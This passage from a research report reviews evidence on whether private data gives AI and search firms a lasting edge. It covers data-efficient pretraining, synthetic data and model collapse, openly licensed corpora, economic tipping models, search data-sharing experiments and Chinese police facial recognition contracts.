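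Other work supports the finding that better data makes training much more efficient. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine public datasets. After a trillion tokens of the best one, Nemotron-CC-HQ, it matched SmolLM2, a model of the same size trained with about 11 times as much compute. SmolLM2 also had a different training recipe, so data may not explain the whole difference. Idahl, in *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, cites reported efficiency gains of six- to ninefold from curation, filtering and synthetic data, and argues that open projects should spend at least 80 per cent of their compute on data work.

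Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. But estimates of that progress are very uncertain. The newsletter's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

### Getting more from a fixed dataset

A developer that lacks private data can try to train a better model on the text it has. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could become with only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. With ordinary settings, making the model larger or training it for more passes over the text eventually led to overfitting.

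They first tried stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its training text. The best setting for weight decay, a form of regularisation, was about 30 times the usual value for their largest models. When they tuned it together with the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, loss kept falling as models grew, towards a projected limit of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

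They then trained several models on the same text, each from a different random starting point, and averaged their predictions. This method, called an ensemble, helps because each model tends to pick up different patterns. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the projected limit for a single model of any size. The projected loss for an unlimited number of models of unlimited size was 3.17.

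Kim and colleagues converted these results into data efficiency, which is how many times as much text the ordinary recipe would need to reach the same loss. Regularisation alone made training 2.29 times as data-efficient, and adding ensembles raised this to 5.17 times. Both figures are extrapolations to infinite size. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was 3.75 times as data-efficient as the ordinary recipe. The gains were similar with up to 1.6 billion tokens of text, the most they tried.

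An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, because every model in it has to process every request. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text and trained one small model on a mixture of that text and the original data. The small model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement.

They also tried the approach on specialist data, which is closer to what a hoarder might hold. They trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model further on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained this way averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained in the standard way on the whole collection averaged 39.2 per cent. Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but the comparison favours their method because it sets eight models against one. A single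 model trained on the 4 billion tokens with improved settings averaged 35.8 per cent.

Researchers have since pushed the figures higher. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) reported about 12.9-fold data efficiency on loss, and 16-fold on three benchmarks, for a model with 1.8 billion parameters trained on 100 million tokens. They saved many versions of the model during a few long training runs, trained each version partly to imitate the one before, and learned how much weight to give each in the final average. A well-tuned ordinary ensemble already reached about 10-fold in the same setting. Baron and colleagues lowered perplexity by 14 per cent compared with earlier recipes, using the same amount of text. Min found that more repetitions become useful if the model processes smaller batches of text and the developer repacks the documents into new sequences for each pass.

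All of these methods substitute compute for data, and they do so inefficiently. Mandal and colleagues' best result took 960 passes over the text, which for a model of a given size is about 74 times as much training compute as a single pass over 12.9 times as much text. The methods therefore suit a developer with plenty of chips and too little data. A start-up short of both would gain much less, and if these methods replaced private data, the advantage would pass to whoever had the most compute.

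These methods narrow a data-rich developer's lead even if that developer uses them too. If two developers both made their text go five times as far, the ratio between their stocks would stay the same, but the difference in loss would shrink by around 40 per cent under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. It is uncertain whether the gains would hold for frontier developers, which train on tens of trillions of tokens, more than 100,000 times as many as in these experiments.

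### Rewriting text and inventing it

Developers can also enlarge a dataset by having a model write more of it. To find out when this works, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web text with three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten in clear, encyclopedic English, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and textbook chapters that a model wrote from keywords or outlines.

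| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | No faster |
| One third rewritten pages, two thirds web text | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster, with larger amounts of data |
| Textbook chapters only | Clearly worse |
| One third textbook chapters, two thirds web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbook chapters, one third web text | Worse |

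The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30 per cent. Generators larger than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably produce better text, so a small developer could also produce good rewritten text with a free open-weight model. This weakens Radsch's objection that only developers with highly capable models can make good synthetic data.

A frontier developer would probably gain less than the five- to tenfold speed-up. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web pages as their baseline, and they liken the encyclopedic rewriting to aggressive filtering. Some of the benefit must come from cleaning up bad pages, which developers already do in other ways. Larger models also tolerated synthetic text less well than smaller ones.

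The gain was smaller in a stricter test by Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026). In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, they again started with 200 million real tokens and kept the strong regularisation from their earlier work. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to rewrite each document up to 32 times. Mixing the rewrites with the originals lowered loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41, equivalent to having 1.48 times as much real data, and the benefit had levelled off by the 32nd version.

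Joining all the rewrites of a document into one long text raised the figure to 1.64. Inserting explanations of how each part of the document leads to the next raised it to 1.80. These gains were in addition to those from ensembles.

The result may depend partly on knowledge from outside the experiment's 200 million tokens. Llama 3.1, which generated the rewrites, had learned from far more text and may have passed some of that knowledge to the smaller model through them. Kim and colleagues give reasons to think that this is not the whole explanation, but they did not train a generator from scratch on the limited data. Whether the generator's extra knowledge helped hardly matters to a small developer, which can download Llama for free, but it matters a great deal to a developer at the frontier, which has no stronger model to do the rewriting.

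Rewriting also adds no new facts about the world. It can help a model learn more from a document, but a developer that has never had a hospital's records or a bank's internal files cannot get their contents this way.

### Model collapse

If models learn from text that other models wrote, errors could build up from one generation to the next. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made this worry famous as model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

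Rare things disappear first. Something that occurs once in every million samples has about a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a set of a million. If it is absent, the next model, trained on that set, will not produce it, so the loss is permanent. Over many generations, the output becomes less varied.

This is a direct argument for hoarding. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that there may be a "first mover advantage", because later developers will struggle to train models without web pages collected before language models became common or large amounts of human-produced data. They also expect records of how people interact with AI models to become more valuable.

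*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages had AI-generated text in August 2026, and that the share had been rising by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that detected AI text increased sharply after late 2022 in two well-known public training datasets, FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC.

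But older web pages are hard to monopolise, because Common Crawl still makes them available. DCLM, a widely used public dataset, contains only pages crawled between 2013 and 2022, and it came second to Nemotron-CC-HQ in Nezhurina and colleagues' trillion-token runs. The argument for a first-mover advantage is therefore much stronger for interaction data than for old web pages.

Collapse also depends on discarding the real data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested this more systematically in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), using sequences of language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters. Loss rose from one generation to the next when each model's output replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when they added the output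 to all the earlier data.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues checked whether the difference between accumulating and replacing data came simply from having more text. Entirely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate still made the models worse, though more slowly, so size alone did not explain it. Earlier researchers had proved, for a simple linear model, that error grows without limit if each new dataset replaces the last. Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended that analysis and proved that error stays below a fixed bound if data accumulates. Their language experiments were tiny, however, and started from simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With images, accumulating data slowed the deterioration but did not stop it.

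Some researchers doubt that accumulation solves model collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) showed that in a regression problem (predicting a number from other numbers), as little as 1 per cent synthetic data can stop larger datasets from improving the result. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that accumulation only delays collapse.

Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions, ranging from any increase in error to error that grows without limit. Two research teams looked at the same chart, in which error doubled and then levelled off, and only one called it collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic versions mostly assume that developers delete their old data, which real developers have no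 reason to do, but they still regard the loss of rare material as a real risk. Schaeffer also worked on the paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so this assessment is not independent of that work.

Experiments closer to real pretraining support a moderate view. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse after one round of training on rewritten pages, but mixtures with invented textbooks did show some of the patterns that the theory predicts. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that training stays stable if each round includes a high enough share of real data. A developer therefore needs a continuing supply of real text, but not text that its rivals lack. Rare material is an exception, because if only one company has good records of unusual diseases or machine faults, its rivals can't replace them by rewriting common examples.

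### Training on openly licensed text alone

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a developer also gives up most of the public web. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, they collected eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The 30 sources include scientific papers, government documents, old books, court decisions and open-source code. They left out synthetic text because it is legally unclear whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed material can carry an open licence.

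Kandpal and colleagues first trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. Their collection beat the other openly licensed ones on every benchmark. FineWeb, a set of filtered web pages not limited to open licenses, did better on most tests, but the open collection scored higher on two that reward academic and scientific knowledge. The open collection did clearly worse on everyday common sense, and Kandpal and colleagues point out that it has few personal blogs, tutorials or pages about hobbies and sport.

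They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on one trillion and two trillion tokens. The one-trillion-token model beat models with similar training budgets, including the first Llama, on more than half of the benchmarks, and did especially well at programming. The two-trillion-token model was competitive with Llama 2, although some sources had to be repeated up to 16 times. Both comparisons are with models from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a newer model trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both Comma models on most tests, but it had so much more training that the difference cannot be attributed to licensing.

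Nezhurina and colleagues later compared datasets using about ten times as many tokens as Kandpal and colleagues used in their controlled test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for identical models with 1.7 billion parameters. The average covers 11 benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

| Dataset | Mainly openly licensed? | Training tokens | Average | MMLU | HellaSwag |
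|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | No | 1 trillion | 67 | 52 | 74 |
| FineWeb-Edu | No | 1 trillion | 60 | 32 | 70 |
| FineWeb-Edu | No | 300 billion | 57 | 26 | 67 |
| MixtureVitae | Yes | 300 billion | 56 | 39 | 55 |
| Comma (from the Common Pile) | Yes | 300 billion | 50 | 27 | 53 |
| Common Corpus, English part | Yes | 300 billion | 47 | 25 | 45 |

With equal training, a model trained on the Comma dataset scored 7 points lower than one trained on FineWeb-Edu. That gap is substantial, because more than tripling the training tokens raised the FineWeb-Edu model's score by only 3 points.

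Models trained on MixtureVitae came within a point of those trained on FineWeb-Edu in average benchmark score. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) built *MixtureVitae* mostly from permissively licensed text and added a large amount of instruction and reasoning material, much of it synthetic. Its strong average comes almost entirely from two benchmarks where this kind of material helps. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu led by 64 per cent to 59. MixtureVitae also includes some text that its makers consider low-risk rather than openly licensed, and it uses the kind of synthetic data that Kandpal and colleagues avoided. The result therefore shows how far a careful mixture can make up for a restricted supply of text, under a looser definition of what is allowed.

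*Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a smaller model with similar results. TinyComma has 1.8 billion parameters and was trained only on the Common Pile. It did better than other open models of about its size, but worse than the Comma models and models trained on legally riskier text.

These tests restrict data more than a rival's hoarding would. A developer without access to private archives can still use FineWeb-Edu or Nemotron-CC-HQ, whereas the Comma models were trained without most of the web. Even so, they roughly matched commercial models from about two years earlier with the same training budget. If copyright law closed the web to everyone except companies that could pay for licences, the gap in the table would be a better estimate of what other developers would lose.

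### Small models and missing datasets

Applying any of these results to frontier models is risky because dataset rankings can change with model size. Nezhurina and colleagues found that most datasets kept their relative order as models grew, but MixtureVitae was near the bottom with 130 million parameters and in the upper group with 1.7 billion. A developer who tested only at the smaller size would have rejected one of the better datasets. Nobody knows which other rankings would change if models grew another thousandfold.

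The experiments also mostly test pretraining, and they measure results by loss or simple multiple-choice questions. They provide little evidence about the expert examples and graded tasks that developers use in post-training, where exclusive data may now be most valuable. Patel and Han left out expert-written material and newly collected sources, and they list the value of new high-quality data as a question for future research.

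The most direct test of whether hoarding data gives a developer an advantage would be to train two frontier models the same way, one with a company's private data and one without, and then measure how much public data, synthetic text or extra compute the second needs to catch up. Only the company that holds the data could do this. Developers may well run such comparisons internally, but no outside researcher has tested a private dataset on a frontier model.

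## Learning from users: economic models and experiments in web search

Researchers have come closer to such a test in web search. A search engine records which results people click, keeps the records private and uses them to rank results for later users. In principle, this creates a data feedback loop. Economists have worked out when such a loop would lead one firm to dominate a market, and three research teams have measured what happens when a search company gains or loses data.

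### How a market tips to one firm

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, modelled two firms that offer a free service, such as search, and earn money in proportion to their number of users. The firms take turns investing in quality, and users move towards the better product. Raising quality by an amount x costs a firm

c = γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

D is the firm's share of users in the previous period. γ sets how expensive innovation is for every firm, and α sets how much a lack of user data adds to that cost. A firm that served the whole market pays only the first term, while a firm that had no users pays an extra αx.

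The market then tips in steps:

1. One firm has a slightly better product, and so slightly more users.
2. Those users generate data, which makes the firm's next improvement cheaper than its rival's.
3. The firm improves its product by more than the rival does, and the quality gap widens.
4. More users switch, which raises the rival's costs further, and the cycle repeats until the leader has all or nearly all of the market.
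5. The rival stops innovating, because the leader could match any improvement at a lower cost. The leader knows this and cuts its own investment too.

After that, the data is mainly a barrier to entry. A competitor could hire the leader's best engineers but would not get its data. A newcomer that also relied on user data would need to win more than half of the market with its first product, unless it could innovate much more cheaply than the incumbent.

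Tipping is very hard to avoid in this model. Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that, as the number of periods grows, there are fewer and fewer starting positions from which neither firm ever takes the whole market. In one of their illustrations, where γ is 1, α is 0.4 and the firms compete for 30 periods, competition can last only if the initial quality gap falls within a range less than 0.13 wide. The full scale, from one firm's total dominance to the other's, is 2 wide.

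The result depends on the assumption that quality can rise forever. The leader's cost advantage comes from its market share, so the advantage never fades, however good the product already is. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that if quality had an upper limit, a smaller firm that kept some of its users would catch up.

They also show that if data from one market lowers the cost of innovation in another, the leader in the first market can enter the second and tip it as well. They call this a domino effect.

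As a remedy, they propose making the firms share user data. Both would then face the lower cost, γx²/2, and the force that tips the market would disappear. Whether society gains is less clear, because two firms would be paying for innovation instead of one. Their numerical results suggest that the benefits outweigh the costs when α is large.

### Learning across users and about one user

In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2020) distinguish two ways a firm can learn from customers. Google Maps learns across users, so each driver's movements improve the traffic forecast for all drivers. Google's Nest thermostat learns about one user, adapting to a household's habits in a way that does not help other households.

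Across-user learning lets an incumbent offer everyone a better product, including people who have never used it. Learning about an individual user only helps a firm keep its existing customers, who would lose their personalised settings by switching. It gives the firm no advantage in attracting new customers, because neither it nor its rival has learned anything about them yet.

In Hagiu and Wright's model, two firms compete on price and may sell below cost to gain customers and their data. The condition for the incumbent to win is the same whether firms learn across users or about each individual user, but the winner earns more when learning is across users. When learning is about individual users, customers foresee that they will become tied to the product and demand a lower price in advance.

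The winner is the firm that would create more value from now on if it kept all the customers. An entrant with less data can therefore beat the incumbent if its product improves faster with each new customer, or keeps improving for longer. The incumbent's advantage also shrinks as both firms learn from their data and approach the point where more data adds nothing.

Search combines both kinds of learning. Users become attached to an engine that knows them, so they want to pick the one that will improve most, which is the one they expect other people to choose. Hagiu and Wright conclude that this combination probably gives Google a true network effect, even though switching to Bing costs nothing.

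Hagiu and Wright nevertheless criticize how people use the idea. Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge* quotes Hagiu calling the belief in an unbeatable cycle of customers and data "usually wrong". *Data-enabled learning*, a piece the two wrote for policymakers, attributes exaggerated claims of lock-in to a habit of treating all learning from data as an ordinary network effect.

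The two models disagree less about concentration than this suggests. In Hagiu and Wright's basic model, one firm also ends up serving everyone, but it is the firm that creates the most value. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, a small early lead can decide the outcome, and innovation then dries up. Hagiu and Wright's more favourable result depends on firms charging prices, at least when learning is across users. If products are free, an entrant can't use discounts to make up for a product that is worse today but would be better later. Search engines are normally free, so the result may not hold for them.

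Hagiu and Wright are also more cautious about forced data sharing. An entrant that expects to receive the incumbent's data has less reason to compete for customers now. If the entrant's product is fairly strong, but not strong enough to win by itself, customers can lose more from weaker price competition than they gain from the sharing.

### An example with 90 and 10 per cent of users

How quality rises with data matters a great deal. Suppose one firm handles 90 per cent of 100 million monthly searches and another handles the remaining 10 per cent. Quality could rise logarithmically, by one point each time a firm's data doubles, or proportionally, by one point for every 100 million searches.

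| Months | Large firm's searches | Small firm's searches | Quality gap, logarithmic | Quality gap, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 million | 10 million | 3.17 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 900 million | 100 million | 3.17 | 8 |
| 100 | 9 billion | 1 billion | 3.17 | 80 |

In the logarithmic case the gap is log₂(90t) − log₂(10t), where t is the number of months. The t cancels out and leaves log₂ 9, or 3.17. In the proportional case the gap is 0.8t, so it grows every month. If quality had a ceiling, both firms would approach it and the gap would shrink towards zero.

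The advantage of a head start also shrinks in the logarithmic case. If the small firm had begun 100 months after the large one, it would be 9.8 points behind after its first month but only 4.2 after its 100th.

The example holds market shares fixed, but a feedback loop requires users to respond to quality. If half of the small firm's users left because of the 3.17-point gap, the large firm would collect 95 per cent of new data and the gap would gradually widen towards 4.25 points. More users could then leave, and so on. Even with logarithmic returns, a market could tip if users were sensitive enough to quality. To find out whether it will, researchers need to measure how much quality improves with more data and how many users better quality attracts.

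### Cliqz: the same algorithm with less data

In early 2024 the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which is sceptical of treating data as a barrier to entry, said there was "scant empirical evidence" for data network effects. Journals have published several experiments since then.

In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025), Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues report a test with Cliqz, a small Munich search engine that has since closed. Cliqz kept its algorithm and index of web pages fixed and changed only the amount of user data. It also sorted a week of German search queries from April 2020 by how often people had entered them.

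| Queries, from most to least popular | Average searches per query that week | Share of all searches |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2 per cent | 72.1 | 11% |
| Next 0.8 per cent | 9.8 | 6% |
| Next 4 per cent | 3.2 | 10% |
| Next 20 per cent | 1.2 | 18% |
| Remaining 75 per cent | 1.0 | 56% |

Klein and colleagues drew 1,000 queries from each group, and Cliqz produced results for these queries at 12 levels of data, from 0.1 per cent of its records to 100 per cent. To simulate having half the data, for example, it cut a count of ten past clicks to five. Human raters then scored a sample of the results, along with results from Google and Bing, on a seven-point scale without knowing which engine had produced which.

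For the three most popular groups of queries, the quality of Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20 per cent of its data, and was by then similar to Google's. For the two rarest groups, which made up 74 per cent of searches, Cliqz's results were much worse than Google's even with all its data, but were still improving as it used more. Google's own results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones. A second measure, the overlap between Cliqz's top five results and Google's, showed the same pattern.

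This is strong evidence that user data improves search results, because nothing else changed. The size of the effect is less certain. Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative, partly because Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller datasets. But Cliqz rounded click counts down, which could exaggerate the effect for rare queries. If only one person had ever clicked a result, that click disappeared at every data level below 100 per cent, whereas deleting half the data at random would have kept it half the time.

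"Rare" here also means rare among Cliqz's few users. Google may have received many times a day a query that one of them typed in a given week. The experiment therefore can't show how good Cliqz would have become with Google's data, and Klein and colleagues leave that question open.

They conclude that compulsory data sharing is necessary for competition in search, but probably not sufficient. (Jens Prüfer, who worked on both this study and the tipping model, had already proposed such sharing in 2012.) They also note that market shares hardly moved in the year and a half after Microsoft added ChatGPT to Bing in February 2023. They take this as a sign that even a large investment in the algorithm can't make up for Google's other advantages, but it might equally mean that people don't change search engines when quality improves.

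### Bing with Google's data

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, studied that possibility directly. They recruited 2,354 people who used search engines on desktop computers and recorded their searches with a browser extension.

When the researchers asked Google users to choose an engine, only 1.2 per cent chose Bing. They offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58 per cent of the Google users in it switched. When these people could choose freely again, a third stayed with Bing, and most of those who stayed said it was better than they had expected. Many people apparently prefer Google partly because they have never properly tried Bing.

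To see how much quality matters, the researchers secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some of the people they had paid to switch. These users rated Bing lower, but its market share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The standard error was 2.9 points, so the true effect could be anything from zero to a fall of about 9 points.

Allcott and colleagues then used Bing's internal logs to estimate the value of data. They followed 43,991 search terms that had not appeared on Bing in the previous year and measured how often people clicked the top result as searches for each term accumulated. The click-through rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of past searches, so each doubling brought a similar gain. From this they estimated that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent.

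They combined both sets of estimates to simulate the US desktop market, counting only Google and Bing.

| Scenario | Google's share |
|---|---|
| Current situation | 88.9% |
| Google shares its data with Bing | 88.9% |
| Chrome users must choose an engine | 87.6% |
| Users are attentive, well informed and free of switching costs | 75.7% |
| The same, and Google shares its data | 75.6% |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.0% |
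| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.2% |

Sharing data barely changes anything, because it improves Bing only slightly and users hardly react to the improvement.

Allcott and colleagues warn that their analysis of data "requires strong assumptions" and is more speculative than their other findings. Click-through rates can change for reasons unrelated to data. For example, people who search for a news story on its second day may already know the main facts and not need to click. To remove such effects, the researchers assumed that more data changes clicks only by changing which results Bing shows and in what order. They also estimated the curve from new search terms and extended it to much more popular ones.

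Two checks make the finding more credible. An earlier study of search logs found that going from 300 to 1,900 searches raised the click-through rate by about 2 percentage points, and the new estimates imply an increase of 1.5 points. Allcott and colleagues also repeated the simulation with the strongest response to quality that their experiment allowed, and data sharing still had only a minor effect. But they didn't model how either company might change its investment or product design in response.

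Allcott, Castillo and Musolff have worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft supplied the Bing data. Gentzkow has been a litigation consultant for Google and a member of a research network that Microsoft funds. The result on data sharing supports Google's long-standing argument that returns to data diminish quickly, although it comes from Microsoft's data.

### Withdrawing the leader's suggestions

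*Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) reports the largest experiment, which took place in China with a technology company whose mobile app had recently added search. As people typed, the app listed suggested searches. The company generated some of these itself and paid the country's leading search engine for others.

For 108 days in 2021, the company removed the leader's suggestions for half of 2.39 million users, whom it had selected at random. This group clicked on suggestions 4.6 per cent less often than the group that still had the leader's. Lei and colleagues estimate that a 10 per cent fall in clicks on suggestions reduces clicks on the top search result by 1.85 per cent, so the experiment would have reduced clicks on the top result by about 0.9 per cent. The users who lost the leader's suggestions didn't search less, but they used the ordinary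 search button 5.7 per cent more.

The company lost access to the leader's suggestions, which combined the leader's data with its methods for predicting what people want, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The 4.6 per cent therefore measures the value of the leader's finished product to a smaller company. The effect of sharing search logs might be larger or smaller.

The loss also shrank over time, from between 8.1 and 9 per cent in the first three weeks to between 3.6 and 4.5 per cent towards the end. Lei and colleagues found that it shrank among new users as well, which suggests that people had not simply got used to worse suggestions. The loss was also smaller for queries that people had already entered more often. The most likely explanation is that the company's system improved as it collected clicks on its own suggestions, which the leader's suggestions had previously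 crowded out.

Using a leader's outputs therefore slows a firm's collection of its own data. A one-day follow-up with 250,000 users tested moving the leader's suggestions lower in the list as a compromise. This reduced clicks by 3.6 per cent, compared with 6.4 per cent when the suggestions were removed, and gave the company's own suggestions more exposure.

Lei and colleagues think access to a leader's data can help a young product but doubt that it would change the market's structure. They cite an earlier version of Allcott and colleagues' work for this, so their doubt is not independent evidence.

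### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Klein and colleagues support the European Union rule that lets search engines request query data from the largest platforms, whereas Allcott and colleagues expect such sharing to have little effect. They disagree partly because of the size of the company that would receive the data. In the market that Allcott and colleagues modelled, Bing has a share of about a tenth, so access to everyone's searches would double its data about three times. An engine with a thousandth of the market would get about ten doublings. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling adds the same amount of quality, so the smaller engine would gain about three times as much.

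The studies also define rare queries differently. In the Cliqz data, the rare groups average about one search a week among a small population and account for 74 per cent of searches. Allcott and colleagues count a query as rare if people entered it on Bing fewer than 100 times in a year, and find that these queries make up 38.7 per cent of Bing searches. Bing has already gathered data on many queries that would be new to a small competitor.

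Lei and colleagues' results seem to contradict the Cliqz experiment because the Chinese company lost most clicks in popular categories, but a popular category such as health contains many rare queries. The company was also newer to search than Cliqz and may have lacked good suggestions even for common subjects.

The most important difference between the studies is that Klein and colleagues measured the quality of results, while Allcott and colleagues also measured whether quality changes people's choice of engine. Both could be right, because Google's data could make a small engine much better without persuading many people to use it. The experiments provide good evidence that data improves search, but only weak evidence that better search attracts enough users to keep the loop going. Google's position seems to depend at least as much on defaults and people's unfamiliarity with the alternatives.

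None of the experiments tested the longer-term argument for sharing data. Prüfer and Schottmüller expect sharing to encourage investment, because a competitor would know that the leader could no longer copy its improvements at a lower cost. Testing this would take years and require a market in which sharing had happened.

### From search engines to AI models

Language models also show diminishing returns to data, and in pretraining the returns diminish faster than logarithmically. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, if a developer always had nine times as much text as its rival, its advantage in loss would shrink by roughly half each time both datasets grew tenfold.

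The division between common and rare cases also applies to language models, but less strictly. A search engine learns which page answers an unusual query mainly from clicks on that query and similar ones. A language model can often infer the answer to a new question from related text in its training data, unless the answer depends on facts missing from that data.

On the other hand, the assumption that quality has no ceiling suits AI better than search. Someone who types the name of a bank wants one particular website, and no amount of data can improve on showing it first. Writing software or doing research has no such obvious limit. If user data helps with those tasks, a leader could keep benefiting from it for much longer than Google does from popular queries.

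User feedback is also harder to interpret for chatbots than for search engines. A click shows which of several search results a person preferred, without any extra effort from them, but a chatbot conversation contains no equally simple signal. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) reports that a lack of standards limits how well companies can use the feedback they collect through forms.

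*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models competition between AI providers. A provider's stock of useful data grows in proportion to how much people use its model and to η, the efficiency with which the provider turns usage logs into training material. The stock loses a fraction μ of its value each period because people start asking about different things. Depending on the strength of the feedback loop between usage and data, the market either settles into a stable group of competitors or goes to a single winner.

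With steady usage, such a stock levels off at η/μ times the usage in each period, so what a provider collected long ago hardly matters. If data loses half its value every year, it retains only about 3 per cent of that value after five years. This fits Radsch's view that control over future data increasingly matters more than existing datasets. It also means that a newcomer could overtake an established provider fairly quickly if it won the users.

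It is unclear whether users would move. Defaults matter for AI assistants too, especially those that come with a phone or browser. But companies that pay for AI models can compare them on their own tasks, and are likely to care more about a small difference in quality than someone who searches for free. Providers can also use low prices to win customers, as in Hagiu and Wright's model. *Rethinking Competition Regulation in Generative AI* (2025), a working paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argues that technology giants with large amounts of user data already face stiff competition from start-ups with better algorithms. That is evidence against rapid tipping, but it doesn't rule out the domino effect, in which a company uses data from search to gain an advantage in AI. The search experiments can't show whether this happens, because none of them used search logs to train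 a language model.

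## Fields where data cannot be collected from the web

A language model developer with no private data can start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but a company that wants to pick out one face in hours of street video, or drive a taxi through a city, has no free archive of that size. If exclusive data ever gives a lasting lead, it should be in fields like these. The best evidence comes from facial recognition in China and from self-driving cars.

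### Police surveillance video in China

Facial recognition software learns from many images of the same faces taken from different angles. Chinese police collect video containing such images on a scale no company can match, and they do not publish it. A company that wins a police contract can train on the video and use the data, or the resulting algorithms, in products for shops and other private customers. A 2018 contract with a city police department in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

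In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman used these contracts to estimate how much the data was worth. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms and matched them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and to an official register of new software. They used a neural network to sort the software into products for government, for commercial customers and for no clear customer.

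Firms with government contracts differ from firms without them, and a contract brings money, reputation and contacts as well as data. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared firms whose first contracts came from public security agencies, some of which had much more video to offer than others. They called a contract data-rich if local government bodies had bought more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median for such contracts. Of these firms, 387 began with a data-rich contract and 532 with a data-poor one.

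The effect of the additional data is the increase in output after a data-rich contract minus the increase after a data-poor one. The table shows both increases three years after the contract, adjusted for industry-wide trends.

| Type of software | Additional products, data-poor contract | Additional products, data-rich contract | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Government | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

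The difference of 1.9 commercial products (95 per cent interval roughly 0.8 to 2.9) equals about 20 per cent of what the firms had released before their contracts. The difference could have been negative, because work for the police takes up engineers who might otherwise build commercial products, but the data was apparently useful enough to outweigh that.

The main worry is that better firms won the data-rich contracts, since the winners were older, had more capital and had already released more software. But the two groups' output was growing at similar rates before the contracts, and the estimate barely changed when the researchers allowed for these differences. It also held up when they accounted for contract value and local income, left out Beijing and Shanghai, or left out firms working for their home province. Firms with data-rich contracts also released more software for storing and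 managing data, so they may have gained skills as well as video. Firms already strong in such software should have been best placed to benefit from those skills, but allowing for this barely changed the result.

The study has two weaknesses that these checks cannot fix. Cameras per resident is only a proxy for how much video the agencies and firms shared, because nobody outside them knows the actual amount. The number of products is also a weak measure of their quality, although the researchers found a similar increase when they counted only major releases.

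This is some of the best evidence that private data matters in a field without a public substitute, but it is much weaker evidence that such data concentrates power among developers. Hundreds of firms received contracts that gave them access to large amounts of data, which moderately increased their output but did not give them control of the market. Only the state could decide which firms got access.

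### From unrest to better software

The same three economists and Andrew Kao then studied why the police were buying the technology and whether it worked. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) used news reports to locate 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats in China between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, the police there bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition AI in the next quarter.

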